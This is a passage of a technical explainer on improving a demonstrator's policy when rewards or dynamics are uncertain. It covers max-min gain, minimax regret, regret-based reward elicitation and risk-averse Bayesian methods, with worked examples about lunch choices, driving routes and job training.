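With more than three dishes, or with several states, the share of all directions that do no harm under two given reward functions is still (180 − θ)/360. But the set of admissible reward functions can then have many extreme members, and each one rules out more changes. In the earlier example with ten states, four actions and an optimal demonstrator, a change must not make any of 30 departures more frequent. If each departure were equally likely to become more or less frequent, independently of the others, about one change in a billion would meet this condition.

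### Room to move

The angles include changes in every direction, but the colleague can't make some of them, such as taking away a dish that she never brings.

| Status quo | Changes open to her | Permitted if he always takes A | Permitted if he likes A, then B, then C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20%, B 40%, C 40% | 360 degrees | 60 degrees | 120 degrees |
| Always C | 60 degrees | Only A for C | 60 degrees |
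| Always B | 60 degrees | Only A for B | Only A for B |
| Always A | 60 degrees | None | None |

If a colleague has been bringing him C every day, learning that he prefers B to C allows her to make any change she likes. The same information permits no new changes for a colleague who has been bringing him B.

### The largest guaranteed gain

Often many changes pass the rule, and the helper has to pick one. A natural choice is the policy whose gain over the status quo is largest in the worst case:

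max over π of min over R in K of [ J(π; R) − J(π₀; R) ].

This works only if K leaves out the constant reward function, under which no policy gains anything, and if the scale of the rewards is fixed. Without a fixed scale, a policy that is worse under one reward function would be arbitrarily worse under large multiples of it. The result is never negative, because the helper can always keep the status quo. If it is positive, the chosen policy is strictly better under every reward function in K. If it is zero, the rule may still permit a change that is better under some reward functions and equal under the rest.

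When K is a polytope whose corners are known, this is a linear programme. The helper maximises a number z, subject to the balance conditions on the frequencies and the requirement that, for each corner, the gain under that corner's reward function is at least z.

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) treats this as a game between an apprentice, who picks a policy, and an opponent, who picks the reward function. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and safety, with nonnegative weights that add up to one. The apprentice therefore knows which direction of each feature is good, but not how much each feature matters. The opponent's best choice is to put all the weight on the feature where the apprentice gains least, so the guaranteed gain is the smallest improvement in any feature.

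Suppose a delivery driver scores 0.4 for speed and 0.4 for safety, and there are two other routes.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Gain if only speed counts | Gain if only safety counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The driver's own | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Motorway | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Back roads | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Motorway and back roads, half the time each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Neither route passes the unanimity rule alone, but alternating between them gains 0.1 whatever the weights are. If the signs of the weights on two features are known, the possible weights span 90 degrees, and the rule permits changes spanning 90 degrees.

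If the apprentice doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. When every feature has its negative, the guaranteed gain is always zero and the apprentice can only imitate the driver. Knowing one feature's sign is better than knowing none. Suppose safety is good but speed could be good or bad. Taking the motorway on one trip in three and the back roads otherwise keeps speed at 0.4 and raises safety to 0.6. The guaranteed gain is still zero, because speed may be all that counts, but the unanimity rule permits the change.

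When the demonstrator was optimal, the helper could only imitate him, because his behaviour was her only evidence about the reward function. Here the demonstrations only measure the status quo and don't narrow the set of reward functions, so the demonstrator doesn't need to be competent.

Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights on the features, computes the best policy for those weights, and compares that policy's features with the demonstrator's. It then shifts weight towards the features on which the policy did comparatively badly, and repeats. The policy it returns is a random mixture of all the policies it computed. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the number of features, so a thousand features take only three times as many rounds as ten. Because the algorithm estimates the demonstrator's features from a sample, the guarantee holds up to a small error and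 with high probability.

They tested it in a simulator of a three-lane motorway, against an earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng that matches the demonstrator's features.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Times off the road per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast demonstrator | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching him | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Game, compared with him | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad demonstrator | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
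| Matching him | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game, compared with him | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The apprentice was safer when its demonstrator was worse. An apprentice compared with a fast driver can't slow down, because slowing down would be a loss if only speed mattered, and at that speed it still hits other cars. An apprentice compared with a slow driver can improve on every feature at once. An apprentice without any demonstrator also drove at medium speed and hit nothing. Someone who cares about collisions might therefore wish the apprentice had started from a different status quo, or from none.

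### When the consequences are uncertain too

The same comparison works if the helper knows the reward function but not the transition dynamics. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, look for the policy with the largest worst-case gain over a company's or a hospital's current one. In one of their examples, the dynamics are one of two possibilities:

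| Policy | Return in the first case | Return in the second case | Worst-case gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| First alternative | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Second alternative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Either alternative, with equal chances | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Only the randomised policy guarantees a positive gain, although a unanimity rule over the two cases would permit all three alternatives.

A common test instead requires the new policy's worst return to be at least as high as the status quo's best. The randomised policy fails because 1.5 is less than 2, and the status quo fails too. The test compares the new policy in one case with the status quo in another, though only one of the cases can be true. A helper would make the same mistake if she compared a proposal's value under one reward function with the status quo's value under another.

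Uncertain dynamics make the calculation much harder than uncertain rewards. Petrik and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, but they can find it efficiently if they know where the status quo's actions lead. Their approximate method assumes they know this, which is often reasonable because the data come from running the status quo. The method changes the policy in states where the model is accurate or the improvement is large, and keeps the status quo elsewhere.

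Economists face a similar choice when they don't know the effect of a programme. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, study records of a training course that people may have joined for unrecorded reasons, such as ambition. If the analyst assumes a limit on how strongly these reasons changed the odds of joining, the data confine the course's average effect on each group to an interval. An analyst who wants to maximise the worst-case gain over training nobody would train a group only if its whole interval lies above zero.

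The formula also covers other status quos. Suppose the effect of training on a group's yearly earnings lies between −200 and 900 euros per person. A town that doesn't train this group will not start, because training might cost each person 200 euros a year, and a town that already trains them will not stop, because stopping might cost each person 900. The two towns have the same evidence and follow the same rule, but they treat similar people differently as long as the interval contains zero.

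Jin and colleagues applied their approach to a large American job training programme. A standard method that does not account for hidden reasons for joining recommended training for nearly everyone. As they increased the allowance for hidden reasons, their own method recommended it for fewer people, favouring those with more education but lower previous earnings.

### Questions that bear on the decision

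If the helper can ask questions, she can save effort by ignoring uncertainty that doesn't affect her choice. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) starts with upper and lower limits on the reward of each state-action pair. Each question halves the range of one reward and can be posed as a gamble, as in Amin and Singh's experiments.

One method for choosing questions starts with the policy that has the smallest maximum regret, or shortfall from the best policy. It then finds the reward function under which that policy's regret is greatest, and the best policy for that reward function. It scores each state-action pair by multiplying the width of its range of possible rewards by how often either of the two policies uses the pair, and asks about the pair with the highest score. The alternative is to ask about the pair with the widest range,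 regardless of how often the policies use it.

They compared the two strategies on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, which gives 50 unknown rewards each. With the first strategy, the policy was nearly optimal after fewer than 50 questions on average and provably optimal after fewer than 100. The strategy asked no questions about most of the rewards and up to eight about a few. When it finished, the ranges still had 67.8 percent of their original total length. The second strategy reduced the total to 15.6 percent, but its regret fell more slowly.

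In a larger problem, with 900 state-action pairs, a computer centre had to divide its resources between two servers. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which concerned only about 12 percent of the pairs. Questions chosen in the same way, but based on the policy with the best worst-case return, concerned 68 percent of the pairs.

Once the maximum regret is zero, one policy is best under every remaining reward function, and the unanimity rule permits a switch to it from any status quo that is worse under at least one of them. But a helper with a particular proposal can stop much earlier, because she needs to ask only about pairs that the proposal would use more often or less often than the status quo does.

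Suppose the colleague wants to move from 20, 40 and 40 percent of A, B and C to 59, 0 and 41. Let A be worth 1 and no lunch 0, with B and C anywhere in between. The gain per lunch is

0.39 − 0.40 R(B) + 0.01 R(C),

which is −0.01 in the worst case. If she asks whether C is worth more than 0.5, either answer removes half of the set, but the worst-case gain is still −0.005 at best and she can't make the change. If she asks whether B is worth more than 0.975 and he says no, she has removed only 2.5 percent of the set and may go ahead.

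As with the gambles, a single wrong answer could make the method's result wrong. The method also takes a lot of computation. In *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, Regan and Boutilier speed it up by working with the policies that are best under at least one admissible reward function. There are usually too many of these, so in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* they add and discard them as the answers come in.

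### Looser rules for what remains

A helper who has no more questions to ask but still wants to act can accept some risk of doing harm. The four changes below to the colleague's arrangements again start from 20, 40 and 40 percent. Assume for now that the values of B and C are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

| New shares of A, B and C | Worst-case gain | Probability of a loss | Average gain | Unanimity | At most a 5% chance of loss | Average |
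|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 0, 40 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |
| 59, 0, 41 | −0.01 | 1% | 0.195 | No | Permitted | Permitted |
| 40, 0, 60 | −0.20 | 25% | 0.10 | No | No | Permitted |
| 21, 0, 79 | −0.39 | 49% | 0.005 | No | No | Permitted |

**Dropping improbable reward functions** solves the problem of the arrangement with 59 percent A, which only a few extreme reward functions had blocked. It gives up the promise that the change does no harm, and it also ignores how large the harm might be. Suppose a change gains 1 with a probability of 97 percent and loses 10 otherwise. A rule that ignores the worst 5 percent of cases permits it. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, instead average over the worst 5 percent, a measure called conditional value at risk. In this example the average is

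(0.03 × (−10) + 0.02 × 1)/0.05 = −5.6,

so a helper who requires it to be at least zero would refuse the change. Their method maximises a weighted sum of this measure and the ordinary average, and the user chooses the weights. It can measure either returns or gains over a demonstrator.

In one test, a demonstrator crossed a grid using only white squares, which left open how bad the red ones were. The policy that maximised the average return took a short cut through red. Under the most cautious setting, the policy that maximised gains over the demonstrator avoided red altogether, while the policy that maximised returns still crossed one red square, because a long detour over white might also lower the return. Brown and colleagues found that their policies beat both a max-min method and one that ignores risk. But they evaluated all the policies on the distribution over reward functions that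 their own method had used for planning, so some advantage was expected. They also warn that the method "does not guarantee safety". *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that such a learner can surpass a demonstrator by imitating him where the value of a state is uncertain and departing from his example where it is confident that a state is good or bad.

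**Minimax regret** needs no probabilities. It gives a missed opportunity the same weight as a harm of the same size, so it doesn't favor the status quo. For the group whose training is worth between −200 and 900 euros, a town risks a regret of 200 per person by training everyone and 900 by training nobody. Jin and colleagues contrast their rule with one by Pu and Zhang that would train everyone in this case. If the town can train a random 82 percent, the greatest expected regret falls to 164 euros per person, whether the effect is at its lowest or its highest. Both towns would then make the same choice, but neither could guarantee that it was no worse than what the town did before. In the experiments of Regan and Boutilier, minimax-regret policies came much closer to the true optimum than policies chosen for their worst-case return.

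Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, extend the idea to any use of a reward function with a definable loss. They call the smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use. For estimating the difference in value between two policies, the best estimate is the midpoint of the possible range, and the uninformativeness is half the range's width. Unanimity depends on the sign of the gain across reward functions, not on the width of the range. A gain known to lie between 0 and 10 has an uninformativeness of 5, and the rule permits the change as long as the gain is positive for at least one reward function. A gain between −0.1 and 0.1 has an uninformativeness of only 0.1, but the rule forbids the change.

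**Averaging the set** permits more change than anything else in the table, because it approves every arrangement that brings more A, whatever happens to B and C. With 21 percent A and 79 percent C, the man loses 0.39 per lunch if B is as good as A and C is worthless. Averaging also depends on how probability is distributed over the set. Lazzati and Metelli show that the usual choice, which makes all rewards between −1 and 1 equally likely, makes some policies more likely than others before anyone observes the demonstrator. They bound the values and advantages instead of the rewards, which makes all deterministic policies equally likely for an optimal demonstrator.

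For an optimal demonstrator, the average reward function, or centroid, is then 1 for the action he takes in each state he visits and 0 for every other action there, after rescaling. For a maximum-entropy demonstrator, it is the logarithm of his choice probability. In the environment where he acted, the best policy for the centroid is also the best for his true reward function, so a helper who switches to that policy completely can safely use the average there.

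No such guarantee covers a new environment. Lazzati and Metelli tested the centroids on a 10-by-10 grid where they swapped the controls for left and right, and those for up and down, after the demonstration. The resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions in the squares he had visited, much like a policy designed to match his frequencies as closely as possible. If he had pressed "right" to reach a square on the right, repeating that action would now lead away from it.
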